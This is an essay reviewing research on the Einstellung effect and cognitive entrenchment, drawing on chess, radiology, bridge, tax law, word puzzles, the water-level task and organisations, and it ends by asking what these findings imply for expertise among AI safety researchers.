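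Radiology is a better test because radiologists are experts who search images for a living. A radiologist who finds one abnormality in an X-ray becomes more likely to miss a second. This error, which researchers call *satisfaction of search*, closely resembles the chess result. Bilalić and McLeod add that radiologists see the second abnormality immediately when it appears alone, much as chess players found the three-move checkmate once the smothered mate was no longer possible.

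However, the resemblance does not establish a shared cause. Sheridan and Reingold describe the mechanisms of satisfaction of search as controversial. The first abnormality may draw attention to similar features, which would fit the chess explanation. More simply, radiologists may stop looking once they have found something. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, note that people who do worse on tests of vigilance and attention are more likely to miss a second target. This suggests that lapses of attention play a part, and these could occur without a familiar idea blocking anything.

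In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules (small abnormal growths) in a series of CT scans. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, and neither did any of the 25 people without medical training who did the same task.

The eye movements make this result quite different from the one in chess. The chess players spent little time looking at the squares they needed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, and that 12 of the 20 who missed it had looked straight at it.

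The tasks differ too. In both experiments, what people expected to find affected what they noticed, but only the chess players had an earlier solution that kept them from seeing a better one. The gorilla was unrelated to the radiologists' task, and they missed it because they were concentrating on nodules, a failure that psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. The gorilla was also dark, while nodules look bright on these scans, and people searching for bright things tend to overlook dark ones.

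Radiologists also have no reason to look for a gorilla. Hults and colleagues describe a more realistic study in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists failed to report the mass, and 15 missed the swollen nodes. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists train to detect findings outside the main purpose of a scan and usually have to report them. These failures therefore matter more than missing a gorilla, but this study also did not show that noticing one finding caused radiologists to miss another.

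The evidence on whether experience protects people from inattentional blindness is mixed. Years of practice did not predict who noticed the breast mass. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees read a case with a gorilla's head hidden in a chest X-ray. Only 34 reported it, and experience made little difference. Experience had a clearer benefit among police officers. During a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. The gun, unlike the gorilla, was something the participants' work teaches them to look for. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues that expertise can make inattentional blindness worse, though it also cites skilled basketball players who noticed an unexpected gorilla more often than novices did.

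The wider claim also covers scientists who hold on to a favoured theory. Bilalić and McLeod take an example from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. The nineteenth-century French neurologist Paul Broca found that French brains were smaller on average than German ones, and explained this by the difference in body size. When he found that women's brains were smaller than men's, he did not make the same correction, because the idea that women were less intelligent did not trouble him. Gould thought such scientists were usually unaware of their bias. In this they resemble the chess players who believed they were searching freely. But the players had not thought of the move they needed, whereas Broca already knew the correction and had used it when he disliked the result. Showing him where to look would therefore not have been enough.

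## The case that more expertise protects against fixation

In Bilalić and colleagues' chess experiments, the strongest players usually found the better move, and the researchers concluded that the way to avoid inflexibility is "not less expertise but more". Other writers, however, often cite these experiments as evidence that expertise makes people fixate on familiar ideas. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019) uses them to explain why experts are less flexible than novices, though it also notes that stronger players were less prone to the effect.

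In their 2010 review, Bilalić and colleagues state that "Expertise does not prevent this bias", and their table of results leaves out the grandmasters, who had avoided the bias completely. Bilalić and McLeod later wrote in Scientific American that enough expertise protects people, which seems to contradict the review. The two statements are compatible if expertise gives partial protection, which is roughly what they found in the three experiments.

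### Grandmasters and the smothered mate

Masters rank above candidate masters and have ratings between 2200 and 2400. International masters are rated between 2400 and 2500, and grandmasters above 2500. Bilalić and colleagues call players about three standard deviations above the average *ordinary experts*, and those more than five above it *super experts*.

In the position with the smothered mate and a shorter checkmate, all 6 grandmasters found the shorter one, as did 3 of the 6 international masters and 2 of the 11 masters. None of the 11 candidate masters found it. The grandmasters noticed the smothered mate first, like everyone else, but still found the shorter checkmate. All the players who failed found the shorter checkmate when a bishop was moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

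If experience blinded people, players below candidate master might have done better, because their habits are less ingrained. The experimenters showed the position to several such players, and none found the shorter checkmate. This is weak evidence against the idea, because most weaker players could not find that checkmate even when it was the only one.

To measure the effect, the experimenters gave 24 of those weaker players, in three groups of eight, only the version without the smothered mate. For each group of experts, they then looked for the weaker group with a matching success rate.

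| Experts who could see both checkmates | Found the shorter one | Weaker players who had only the shorter one | Found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International masters (5 standard deviations above average) | 50% | Class A players (2 above average) | 63% |
| Masters (4 above average) | 18% | Class B players (1 above average) | 13% |
| Candidate masters (3 above average) | 0% | Class C players (average) | 0% |

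In each row, the two groups are three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, apart. The standard Elo formula gives the weaker player's expected score per game as 1 / (1 + 10^(600/400)), or about 0.03. A familiar solution therefore made experts perform like players who would score about 3 points in 100 games against them, counting a draw as half a point.

The estimate of three standard deviations is only approximate. The middle row compares two successes among 11 masters with one among eight weaker players. The bottom row shows only that neither group found the answer, so the candidate masters would have matched any group too weak to solve the problem. The grandmasters all succeeded, so they showed no loss that this method could measure.

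### Eight seconds of searching

Successful and unsuccessful players both searched for roughly eight seconds. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the two groups differed in knowledge, not motivation.

But a grandmaster can do more in eight seconds than a candidate master can. When the candidate masters later saw the position without the smothered mate, they needed 120 seconds on average to find the same checkmate. Masters needed 44 seconds and international masters 23. Some of that delay may have come from seeing the earlier position first, but even the candidate masters in the eye-tracking study, who had not seen it, took 37 seconds. Few candidate masters would have found the checkmate in eight seconds, even without a familiar solution to distract them.

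Part of the effect may therefore have a simpler explanation, which is that having one good answer made everybody stop early, and only the fastest players had found the better one by then. If so, slower experts could gain some of the same protection by making themselves search longer. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Bilalić and McLeod report that players in the eye-tracking study spent an average of 37 seconds on the position with both checkmates and still missed the shorter one. None of the three experiments on expertise required players to keep looking after finding a good move.

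### Finding the best move in more ordinary positions

The smothered mate is unusually memorable, so Bilalić and colleagues ran a second experiment with positions more like those in normal games. They recruited 36 new experts and gave them up to five minutes to find the best move in each of five positions. In one, White could win material with a knight check, or give up the queen for a pawn and force checkmate two moves later. Players who missed a better move then saw a version of the position in which the familiar move no longer worked, and they all found the better move.

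The table gives average results for the four harder positions. The same 24 weaker players again saw only the versions without the familiar solution.

| Experts who had a familiar move available | Found the better move | Weaker players without the familiar move | Found the better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters and international masters | 92% | Class A players | 91% |
| Masters | 69% | Class B players | 66% |
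| Candidate masters | 35% | Class C players | 47% |

Experts again performed roughly like players three standard deviations below them, but stronger players missed far fewer solutions. The strongest players missed 8%, masters 31% and candidate masters 65%. These two results help explain why people cite the study for opposite conclusions. Grandmasters seem to lose about as much skill on the rating scale as candidate masters do, but they start with so much that they still solve nearly everything.

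The fifth position was easier. All the experts found the better move, even with the familiar one available. Fewer than half of the average players did, although all of them found it when the familiar move no longer worked. People are therefore more likely to get stuck when the better solution is harder for them. Candidate masters resisted the effect on an easy problem, but even some of the strongest players got stuck on a harder one.

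In one of the harder positions, the familiar move led to a forced loss. Even so, 3 of the 12 strongest players and at least 10 of the 12 candidate masters missed the better move. This complicates the result of Sheridan and Reingold, whose experts never chose a familiar move that was a blunder, because players must recognize a blunder before they can avoid it.

Sometimes players saw the better move immediately, so they had no familiar idea to overcome. Across the four positions, the strongest group did this 50% of the time, masters 25% and candidate masters 9%. Stronger players were also more likely to find the better move later if they did not see it immediately. In the three positions where anyone saw it immediately, the strongest players found it later in 11 of the remaining 12 cases, masters in 13 of 24 and candidate masters in 11 of 32. Search time again made no clear difference. Candidate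 masters searched for a median of 20 seconds when they succeeded and 22 when they failed.

### How experts misjudged their colleagues

The 12 experts who were too optimistic about candidate masters in the smothered-mate position also overestimated stronger players. They expected 86% of international masters and 74% of masters to find the shorter checkmate, but 50% and 18% did. One expert told the experimenters to find a harder problem, because no master would miss the answer. In the second experiment, the same 12 were nearly right about the strongest players, guessing that 97% would find the better moves when 92% did. But they expected 73% of candidate masters to find them, about twice the actual 35%.

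Bilalić and colleagues take these guesses as a sign that the effect is powerful and hidden. But the 12 had already seen the answers, and a solution usually looks easier once someone has pointed it out, which could also explain their optimism. They might have been just as optimistic about a hard problem with no familiar solution, but the experimenters did not ask them about one. The mathematics teachers made a similar mistake when they misjudged which problems their students would find hard. Whatever the cause, people who already know the better approach seem to be poor judges of whether their colleagues would find it.

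### A plan the players had just rejected

The strongest players might have done better because the "less familiar" moves were familiar to them. To reduce this difference in familiarity, the third experiment used 12 specialists in one chess opening: five grandmasters, four masters and three candidate masters. They had up to ten minutes for each of three positions with Black to move.

In the first position, Black's best plan is to push a pawn to g5, as players of this opening know. In the second, a white bishop stands on e2 instead of d3, and the plan fails. All 12 players solved both. In the third, the bishop is still on e2, but one of White's knights has moved to b3. The knight cannot reach f3 from there to challenge Black's pieces, so the plan works again. Four of the five grandmasters chose it, and none of the other seven players did.

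Most players mentioned the plan but rejected it because they still thought the bishop on e2 would make it fail. The successful grandmasters were also dissatisfied with the other plans, so they went back to the rejected one and examined it more closely. They only then saw what the knight's new position had changed.

Players missed the shorter checkmate because a familiar solution kept them from noticing it, but here they didn't take a good idea seriously because of a familiar objection. Experts may be especially prone to the second mistake, because their knowledge includes which ideas don't work and why.

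The experiment used only one critical position and 12 players, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. If skill made no difference, all four successes would fall among the five grandmasters only about 1% of the time. The source of the grandmasters' advantage is less clear. Bilalić and colleagues accept that the grandmasters evaluated the position better and that this ability depends on knowledge. The position also came from a 1991 game that a specialist in the opening might have known.

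### Stored patterns and automatic habits

Practice creates the habit, so a theory of expertise has to explain how more practice could help people overcome it. Many psychologists hold that practice makes a skill fast, effortless and hard to control. In John Anderson's model of the mind, ACT-R, people learn rules for what to do in a given situation, and a rule gets stronger each time it succeeds. In Gordon Logan's instance theory, every experience leaves its own memory. When a similar problem comes up, people use whichever memory is retrieved first, which is usually one of the most common solution because that solution has the most memories.

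Both theories can explain why the smothered mate comes to mind first, but neither implies that the player must use it. A grandmaster playing 30 club players at once spends about a second on most moves, but can stop at any board that needs more thought. People have some control over even very fast skills. Experienced typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of noticing an error, and expert table-tennis players can adjust the bat in the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight.

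Bilalić and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the patterns that experts store. Gobet and Simon write that chess masters know about 50,000 chunks, each a specific arrangement of pieces in a specific place on the board. They found that players remembered positions less well when the board was mirrored, which suggests that players also store the exact location of the pieces.

In *Templates in chess memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) proposed *template theory*, which adds a larger kind of pattern called a template. A template has a fixed core and slots for details that vary. For example, the core might be a castled king behind its pawns, with a slot for where the enemy bishop stands. A player who knows many templates can notice that a position differs from the usual one by a single piece, and that difference can bring another move to mind.

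Templates could also help players search. In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, Fernand Gobet suggests that they let players store information quickly and think ahead in terms of kinds of position as well as single moves. They may also make up for details that fade from an imagined board. That would have helped with the smothered mate, where players had to spot the alternative after imagining the first move.

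The best evidence for this explanation is how often the strongest players saw the better move immediately. If a player has used the familiar move more often, it should have a stronger rule in ACT-R and more memories in Logan's race, but template theory allows a small detail to bring the rarer move to mind first. However, this argument assumes that the rarer move was less familiar to grandmasters. If they had seen it just as often, all three theories could explain the result. Bilalić and colleagues also accept that both rival theories could accommodate finer distinctions between positions.

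Stored patterns may not be the whole explanation either. Lane and Chang, in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, tested 79 players on their memory for positions and their knowledge of openings and strategy. Among players with the same amount of experience, those who knew more remembered positions better, and this knowledge explained 16% of the variation in memory. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is (still) power* gives the example of a "bad bishop", which has little room to move because pawns block it. Two boards can both contain a bad bishop even when their pieces are arranged almost entirely differently.

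A stored pattern helps in a new situation only if that situation resembles an old one, while a principle can apply to a situation nobody has seen before. But Lane and Chang tested memory, not the Einstellung effect, so their study does not show that understanding principles helps people find a better move when a familiar one is available.

### How much protection the chess results show

Stronger players succeeded more often in all three experiments, a pattern too consistent to dismiss. How much their expertise protected them is less certain. Only six grandmasters tried the smothered-mate position. All six succeeded, but the curve that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to their results gives a typical grandmaster a 64% chance of success. At that rate, all six would succeed about 7% of the time. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that grandmasters are fully immune to fixation, and their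 failures in the later experiments show that they are not.

More importantly, the players could already find every better solution in the first two experiments, so nobody had to invent one. The results show that stronger players are better at recalling a rarer idea while a common one is on their minds. Bilalić and colleagues go further and describe creativity as a consequence of expertise, which these experiments did not test. Knowing many patterns might help little with a problem whose best solution nobody knows yet.

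The experiments also don't show what happens to one person over time. They compare stronger players with weaker ones, who may also differ in talent or in how they study. "More expertise" in this research means a higher rating, which measures results rather than years of play, and someone can remain a candidate master for decades. The research therefore gives no reason to think that more years alone would protect anyone against fixation.

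The experts in Sheridan and Reingold's study did about as well as the protection view would predict, even though they chose the good familiar move as often as novices did. Their ratings averaged 2223 and ranged from 1876 to 2580, so most of them were probably not super experts. In the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, a typical master had a 67% chance of finding the better move in one of its positions, and a typical candidate master had a 37% chance. A player rated 2223 would fall in between, at a little over half. Nine of Sheridan and Reingold's 17 experts (53%) succeeded. The close match is partly luck, since the two studies used different positions.

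The novices' result weakens this case less than it seems to, because a novice who avoids the familiar move may choose something worse. Five strong players and two chess programs rated the quality of every move in the study, and the experts' moves were clearly better overall. Sheridan and Reingold do not report a more direct test, which would compare the move ratings of the nine experts who succeeded with those of the eight who failed.

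Evidence outside chess is thin. Bilalić and colleagues point to a study in which expert firefighters made opposite predictions about how a bush fire would spread, depending on how the researchers presented the problem. One senior expert predicted correctly, which fits the idea of super experts, but this is evidence from only one person. Bilalić and colleagues also acknowledge that experienced operators, including controllers at nuclear power stations, have caused accidents by sticking to practised routines when a system malfunctioned.

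People at work may also have reasons to be inflexible that don't arise in a chess experiment. Trinh argues that experts feel pressure to look competent, which makes them avoid risks and ignore advice. In a small sample of healthcare professionals, others saw those who described themselves as very humble as more flexible as their expertise increased. The study cannot show that humility caused this, but it suggests that skill may protect people less when they have a reputation to defend.

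### Who would count as a super expert in AI safety?

AI safety has no measure of skill comparable to chess ratings. A long career, a senior post or a much-cited paper may reflect skill, but may also reflect timing or popularity. Research that Trinh reviews suggests that becoming an expert takes at least ten years of intense practice, and chatbots like today's became widely available only in 2022. Even the most experienced safety researchers have had less time with these systems than a typical grandmaster has had with chess.

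A more serious difficulty is that the rules of chess never change. A pattern that a player learned at 15 is still correct at 40, so knowledge can keep accumulating. Bilalić and colleagues don't treat poor performance under altered rules as a failure of expertise. They argue that when other psychologists changed the rules of bridge, the result was a new game in which the bridge players were no longer experts. By the same reasoning, if a new kind of AI system differed enough from language models, AI safety would at first have no super experts on it, so nobody would have the additional expertise needed to protect against fixation.

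Researchers would keep part of their advantage on a system that differs less. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, compared chess players on positions from inside and outside the openings they specialised in. Within their specialty, the players performed like players one standard deviation stronger. Outside it, they considered more alternatives but explored each one less deeply. A language-model specialist facing an unfamiliar system might lose some skill but consider a wider range of approaches.

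The plan that chess specialists wrongly rejected suggests a more specific risk. Suppose a researcher has learned not to repeat the same safety test every week, because a model that stays the same after release will give much the same results each time. For a system that keeps learning after release, repeating the test could be one of the best ways to find out whether it has become dangerous. The researcher would already know the method and a good reason not to use it. To see its value, they would have to notice that the reason no longer applied, as four of the five grandmasters did.

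Education researchers call people who can do this *adaptive experts*. *A Theory of Mental Frameworks* describes them as able to restructure what they know to fit a new problem, whereas *routine experts* do well in familiar situations but struggle in new ones. The label is of little use for prediction if people get it only after they have succeeded. But the chess results suggest that adaptive experts could be identified beforehand by their large stock of methods, including rare ones, and their detailed knowledge of when each method fails. A researcher who has worked on several very different kinds of AI system is more likely to have both than one who has spent the same number of years on language models alone.

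## Dane's view that rigidity depends on surroundings, and tests in which the task changes

In Erik Dane's view, two equally skilled people can differ in how rigid they are, because rigidity also depends on how much their work changes and what else they pay attention to. A chess rating, for example, measures how strong a player is, but not whether the player has spent twenty years on one opening or has had to keep learning new ones.

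### How knowledge becomes hard to change

Earlier research suggested that people lose flexibility as they gain expertise. Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, agreed that this can happen but argued that experts can avoid it. Dane uses the term *cognitive entrenchment* for a high level of stability in a person's schemas for a domain. In Trinh's summary of the argument, these schemas become larger, more detailed, more accurate and more closely connected as a novice becomes an expert, and repeated use makes them stable. An experienced doctor, for example, knows which symptoms go together, which test will settle a doubt and which drug to prescribe. These pieces of knowledge support each other, so the doctor can't easily change one without rethinking the rest.

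Stable schemas make experts fast and reliable on familiar problems, but Dane expects them to make it harder to solve problems, adapt to change and generate new ideas. An entrenched doctor might choose the usual treatment when a better one exists, which would be an Einstellung effect like the one in chess. The same doctor might follow an old guideline after a new one has replaced it. This is a different failure, because the familiar method no longer works and the doctor has to learn another. Most experiments relevant to Dane's theory test how people adapt to this kind of change.

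Dane proposes two conditions that should weaken entrenchment. One is a task environment that keeps changing. An emergency surgeon who often sees injuries that don't fit the usual procedure has to keep revising what they know, so their schemas are less likely to become fixed. The other is attention to matters outside the domain. A surgeon who also takes an interest in how airlines prevent accidents can draw on those ideas and rely less on surgical schemas.

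Dane's article is theoretical and draws on other people's studies, reporting no new experiment. Popular accounts sometimes get this wrong. For example, the web page *Cognitive entrenchment* credits Dane with having "demonstrated" that experts often do worse than novices on creative tasks in their own field. Nine years after the article appeared, Trinh wrote that nobody had yet tested either of Dane's remedies or measured entrenchment in organisations.

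The older studies show that changing a task can hurt experts' performance, but the studies differ on how badly. Suppose an expert scores 80 on a task and a novice scores 40, and after the rules change they score 55 and 35. The expert has lost far more than the novice but is still much better at the task. Experience becomes a handicap only if the expert's score falls below the novice's. Anyone deciding who should work on a new problem needs to know whether experts just lose more than novices or end up performing worse than them, and summaries of the research often don't distinguish the two.

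### Bridge and tax law with new rules

In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play altered versions of the card game bridge against a computer. Some changes affected how the game looked, and others altered its deeper structure. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the deeper changes caused the experts more trouble than the novices, who had more difficulty with the changes in appearance. But the experts still outplayed the novices.

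Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, lists this experiment among studies in which novices can outperform experts, because the experts found it harder to adapt to a new bidding procedure. Wiley is right about their difficulty, but it doesn't make them worse players than the novices.

The perceptual changes hurt the novices' play, so it could have got worse after the deep changes too. The experts' larger loss therefore isn't just a result of having more to lose. A better objection to reading that loss as rigidity is that novices may not have known any strategies that depended on the deep rules. Changing those rules would then take useful strategies away only from the experts, whose play would suffer even if they accepted the new rules immediately. To show rigidity, researchers would need to find experts repeating moves that made sense only under the old rules, or taking longer than novices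 to learn the new ones.

A 1991 study of tax law by Garry Marchant and colleagues comes closer to showing that. It compared experienced tax practitioners with students on an introductory course. Trinh reports that new rules interfered with the practitioners' reasoning and made their performance worse, while the students learned quickly and improved. According to Wiley, the participants had just read about a law that disqualified certain standard business deductions, and the expert accountants were less likely than the novices to apply it correctly.

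Unlike the bridge experts, the accountants did worse than novices on a task from their own profession. This may be because more of the bridge experts' old knowledge still helped. A bridge expert can still keep track of the cards and work out what an opponent holds after one rule has changed. The tax problem seems to have depended on a single new rule that contradicted a habit, so the accountants' other knowledge gave them little advantage. Accountants at work could also check the law again or ask a colleague, which might prevent many of these mistakes.

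Wiley describes other tasks on which experts do worse than people with less training, but most reveal little about adapting to change. Doctors, for example, diagnose patients more accurately than third-year interns but remember the exact details of a case less well. Expert programmers are worse than novices at recognising programs they have analysed. In both cases, the experts seem to have focused on what the material meant rather than its precise form, which normally makes them better at their jobs.

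### Baseball fans and word puzzles

Wiley's experiments tested whether knowledge of a subject can act as a mental set. They used the Remote Associates Task, a creativity test in which people see three words and must find a fourth that forms a familiar phrase with each. In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, Wiley (1997) gave a version of the task to 24 students and divided them into two equal groups by their scores on a baseball quiz. Some puzzles began with a word that suggested a baseball term, such as "plate", which suggests "home plate".

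| Type of puzzle | Example and answer | Solved by students who knew less about baseball | Solved by students who knew more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link to baseball | blue, knife, cottage: cheese | 50% | 50% |
| The baseball answer is right | plate, broken, rest: home | 40% | 38% |
| The baseball answer is wrong | plate, broken, shot: glass | 40% | 15% |

The words appeared one at a time. A student who thought of "home" could also fit it to the second word, "broken", and had 12.5 seconds to settle on it before the third word ruled it out. The students who knew more about the sport gave a baseball-related wrong answer on 31% of the misleading puzzles, compared with 11% for the other group, but a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

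Each student saw only five misleading puzzles. On average, the less knowledgeable students solved two and the more knowledgeable fewer than one. Oddly, knowing about baseball didn't help when the baseball answer was right. All the students recognised the baseball terms in a later test, so perhaps both groups could think of "home" but the more knowledgeable group found it harder to give up.

A second experiment, with 40 people, found a similar difference on misleading puzzles: people who knew little about baseball solved 46%, compared with 27% for fans. Wiley also had half the participants first do a memory task that exposed them to wrong answers. Those who knew little about baseball then solved only 32% of the misleading puzzles, so a few minutes of exposure to wrong answers hurt their performance about as much as knowing the sport well would have.

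When people tried the puzzles again, those who knew little about baseball improved more after a break spent on something else, while the fans improved more if they tried again immediately. Wiley suggests that a fan's knowledge brings back the wrong answer each time they return to a puzzle, so they do better to keep working until they get past it. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only about five people in each combination of conditions, and a break also reduced the fans' improvement on puzzles that had nothing to do with baseball. Working with a partner may also help. Wiley and Jolly (2003), in *When two heads are better than one expert*, report a case in which it seemed to benefit knowledgeable people on puzzles of this kind.

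These experiments show that knowledge can hinder people even when they have not just practised the wrong method. They are weaker evidence about experts, because a score of 15 out of 45 on the quiz was enough to count as knowledgeable and the best score in the first experiment was 32. Wiley also points out that the study did not test how experts do on creative problems in their own field.

Bilalić and colleagues object that baseball fans are not experts in word puzzles, much as they object to the altered game of bridge. The objection is a good reason not to conclude that experts are inflexible at the work they have mastered. It matters less for Dane's claims about adaptation, because a person whose field changes may have to do something they have not mastered.

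### Waitresses, bartenders and the tilted glass

The best-known claim that experience makes people worse comes from a simple drawing task. In *The Price of Expertise*, Hecht and Proffitt (1995) showed six groups of 20 people in Munich a picture of a glass tilted by 50 degrees and asked them to draw the surface of the water in it. The correct answer is a horizontal line, because still water stays level, and Hecht and Proffitt accepted any line within five degrees of horizontal. The groups included bartenders and waitresses who carried litre mugs of beer at the Oktoberfest.

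Of the waitresses and bartenders, 32.5% drew the line correctly, compared with 52.5% of the housewives and bus drivers in the comparison groups. Hecht and Proffitt explained that a waitress has to keep the liquid a safe distance from the rim to avoid spilling, so she learns to judge its surface relative to the glass instead of the ground. When the glass tilts, a surface that tilts with it then looks level to her. This is much like Dane's argument, because a way of seeing that works well every day becomes hard to set aside.

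But nearly all of the difference came from the men. Eight of the 20 bartenders drew the line correctly, compared with 15 of the 20 bus drivers. Among the women, five waitresses and six housewives did. Waitresses with more years in the job also made larger errors (a correlation of 0.41). Hecht and Proffitt took this as evidence that the work caused the errors, since a personality trait that draws people to the job would not explain why errors grew with experience. However, waitresses with longer careers are usually older, and older adults tend to do worse on this task.

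In *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited*, Vasta, Rosenberg and colleagues (1997) found the opposite in North America. They compared bartenders, waiters and waitresses with salespeople and clerical workers of the same gender, age and education. The people who served drinks were more accurate on two versions of the task.

Both studies were small, so Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, returned to the Oktoberfest with a larger sample and a preregistered plan. They analysed drawings by 200 servers and bartenders and 170 people without that experience. The table shows the share of each group that drew the line correctly in the two German studies.

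| Group | 1995 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oktoberfest servers | 25% | 65% |
| Bartenders | 40% | 43% |
| Bus drivers | 75% | 29% |
| Students | 73% | 54% |
| Housewives | 30% | not tested |

In the new study, 59% of the experienced people and 51% of the others answered correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average errors were almost the same, at 9.2 and 9.5 degrees. The study had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. The comparison group was mostly students, because the researchers could recruit only 17 eligible bus drivers. But students had done well in 1995, so comparing servers with them should have made it easier to find that servers did worse.

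The researchers also noticed that servers seemed to worry less about spilling than about getting the heavy mugs to the table quickly. If so, the job may not teach people to watch the rim in the way the original explanation requires.

The water-level task is therefore not good evidence that experience makes people worse. Tenney and colleagues name Dane's article among several that cited the 1995 result without mentioning the contrary 1997 result. Dane's theory doesn't depend on the 1995 study, but it has less support than readers may have assumed.

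### Firefighters and chess specialists

*Knowledge partitioning* (Lewandowsky and Kirsner, 2000) reports two experiments in which expert firefighters predicted how bush fires would spread. Their predictions changed with the way a problem was presented. Scientists understand the physics of such fires well, and the experts were usually accurate, but some of their predictions contained large errors. Knowledge partitioning means that people store parts of their knowledge separately and use each part only in certain contexts. An expert may know everything needed for a correct prediction and still fail to use some of it because the context brings a different part to mind.

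This is a problem for Dane's first condition. Fires vary with the wind, the land and the vegetation, so a firefighter's work seems to change enough to prevent entrenchment. Yet varied experience might teach an expert a separate rule for each type of situation without showing how the rules relate to each other. That expert would handle many kinds of familiar fire well but still go wrong when a fire called for a rule they associated with a different type.

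Chess players also do less well outside the openings they specialise in. The advantage of one standard deviation that Bilalić and colleagues found in specialist openings applied to both remembering positions and solving problems. A player rated 2200 would handle problems from a specialist opening about as well as a player rated 2400 without that specialism. Losing this advantage is a large setback, since by the standard Elo formula a player rated 200 points below an opponent can expect to score about 24 points in 100 games.

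Even so, the 2200 player remains far better than the average player. General chess knowledge carries over to unfamiliar openings, although specialist knowledge does not. Expertise can be so narrow that a change of opening removes a large part of a specialist's advantage, even though the board, pieces and rules stay the same.

### Does varied work keep experts flexible?

None of these experiments tested Dane's remedies, because none compared experts from changing surroundings with equally skilled experts from stable ones. A small 2002 study by Susan Barnett and Barbara Koslowski comes closer. They gave hypothetical problems about running a restaurant to restaurant managers, business consultants and college students. *Reuse and Recycle* (Paletz, Kim and colleagues, 2013) reports that the problems were new to everyone and that the consultants did better than the managers and the students. The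 managers relied on their own specific experiences, while the consultants were more likely to use general concepts such as a target market.

Dane's theory would predict this, since consultants deal with many kinds of business and managers with only one. But consultants may also have had more formal education in business, and explaining solutions to hypothetical problems is a large part of their job. The managers might have done better in an actual restaurant, where they could see what was going wrong.

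Paletz and colleagues studied expertise as it developed in a changing environment, in the team of more than 100 scientists who directed two NASA rovers on Mars in 2004. The team had to plan the rovers' activities while dealing with unexpected events and dwindling resources. Planning took 8.5 hours of meetings a day at the start, but only 2 to 2.5 hours by the end of the first 90 days, when the team was still producing a great deal of new science.

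The researchers equated routine expertise with efficiency, while adaptive expertise also required innovation. Both increased in the team over time, so the scientists did not become less inventive as they got faster. This fits Dane's view that people can gain skill in a changing environment without becoming rigid. However, the study followed only one team and had no comparison group with more predictable work. Three months may also be too short for entrenchment to develop, since Dane's argument is about schemas that people have used repeatedly.

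Change alone may not produce adaptive expertise. The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki, who introduced the idea, thought it also requires work that people do mainly for its own sake and a culture that values understanding. Someone who has to deliver results quickly can respond to each change by finding whatever works, without learning why the old method failed. They would then have practised a series of routines and might be no better prepared for the next change.

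Some evidence supports Dane's other condition, attention to matters outside the domain. European CEO's *Why expertise can lead to bad decision-making* describes a 20-year study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared the long-term predictions of specialists with those of people with wide interests. The people with wide interests did better, mainly because they were more willing to change their minds when they saw new evidence. But this doesn't prove that outside interests make people flexible, since open-minded people may be more likely to develop such interests.

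### Bank boards and beliefs about ability

Studies of organisations are more realistic than studies of puzzles, but it is harder to tell what causes their results. In 2016 John Almandoz and András Tilcsik published a study of bankers on the boards of banks. The magazine European CEO reports that boards with many experts were more likely to damage a company's chance of success. Almandoz explains this partly by cognitive entrenchment. In stable conditions, entrenched knowledge may help experts decide faster and more accurately, but they may run into trouble "when the patterns of the past are no longer applicable". His example is the belief that American house prices would keep rising, which proved disastrous in 2008.

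This seems to conflict with Dane's first condition, because Dane expects a changing environment to keep experts flexible, while Almandoz expects experts to struggle when the environment changes. Both can be right if the timing of the change matters. Regular change gives experts practice in revising what they know. Without that practice, experts whose work has been stable for years are at their most rigid when a sudden change comes.

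The bank study is only indirect evidence that individual bankers were rigid. A bank that plans to take larger risks might seek more bankers as directors to manage them. A board full of bankers may also fail because nobody questions an assumption they all share, even if each would have reconsidered it when challenged. Overconfidence could have much the same effect. The study also doesn't compare experts with novices, since a director who isn't a banker may be an expert in law or accounting.

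Trinh studied healthcare professionals to find out why some experts are more flexible than others, drawing on Carol Dweck's research on beliefs about ability. People who believe ability is fixed tend to focus on proving they have it, while those who believe it can grow tend to focus on learning. Trinh expected that pressure to look competent would make experts focus on proving themselves.

In this small sample, the wish to prove oneself partly explained why experts were less flexible. Humility reduced the problem more consistently than an interest in learning did. Trinh also argues that theories like Dane's imply that experts at the same level in the same field are all equally entrenched, which is clearly false. This criticism seems too strong, because two doctors at the same level can have very different patients and outside interests, and Dane expects both to affect how entrenched they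 are.

Still, motives could produce behaviour that looks like entrenchment. *A Perceived Zone of Certainty and Uncertainty* (2021), another theoretical article, proposes that people stay with what they know because they are confident of the outcome and find that comfortable. If this is right, these people can change but prefer not to. Frequent change might then make some experts hold on to familiar methods more tightly, which is the opposite of what Dane predicts.

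### What the two conditions predict for safety researchers

AI safety seems to meet Dane's first condition easily, because developers keep releasing more capable models and researchers have to keep up with them. On this basis, safety researchers should be less entrenched than experts in fields that change little from decade to decade.

In Dane's theory, though, the changes matter only if they force people to revise what they know. A researcher who has run similar safety tests on ten successive language models has done much the same work each time, even though the models changed a great deal, like a restaurant manager who gets a new menu every season. A researcher whose methods have repeatedly stopped working has had much more practice in replacing them. The two could have spent the same number of years in the field, but Dane's theory predicts that the second would adapt better to a new kind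 of AI system.

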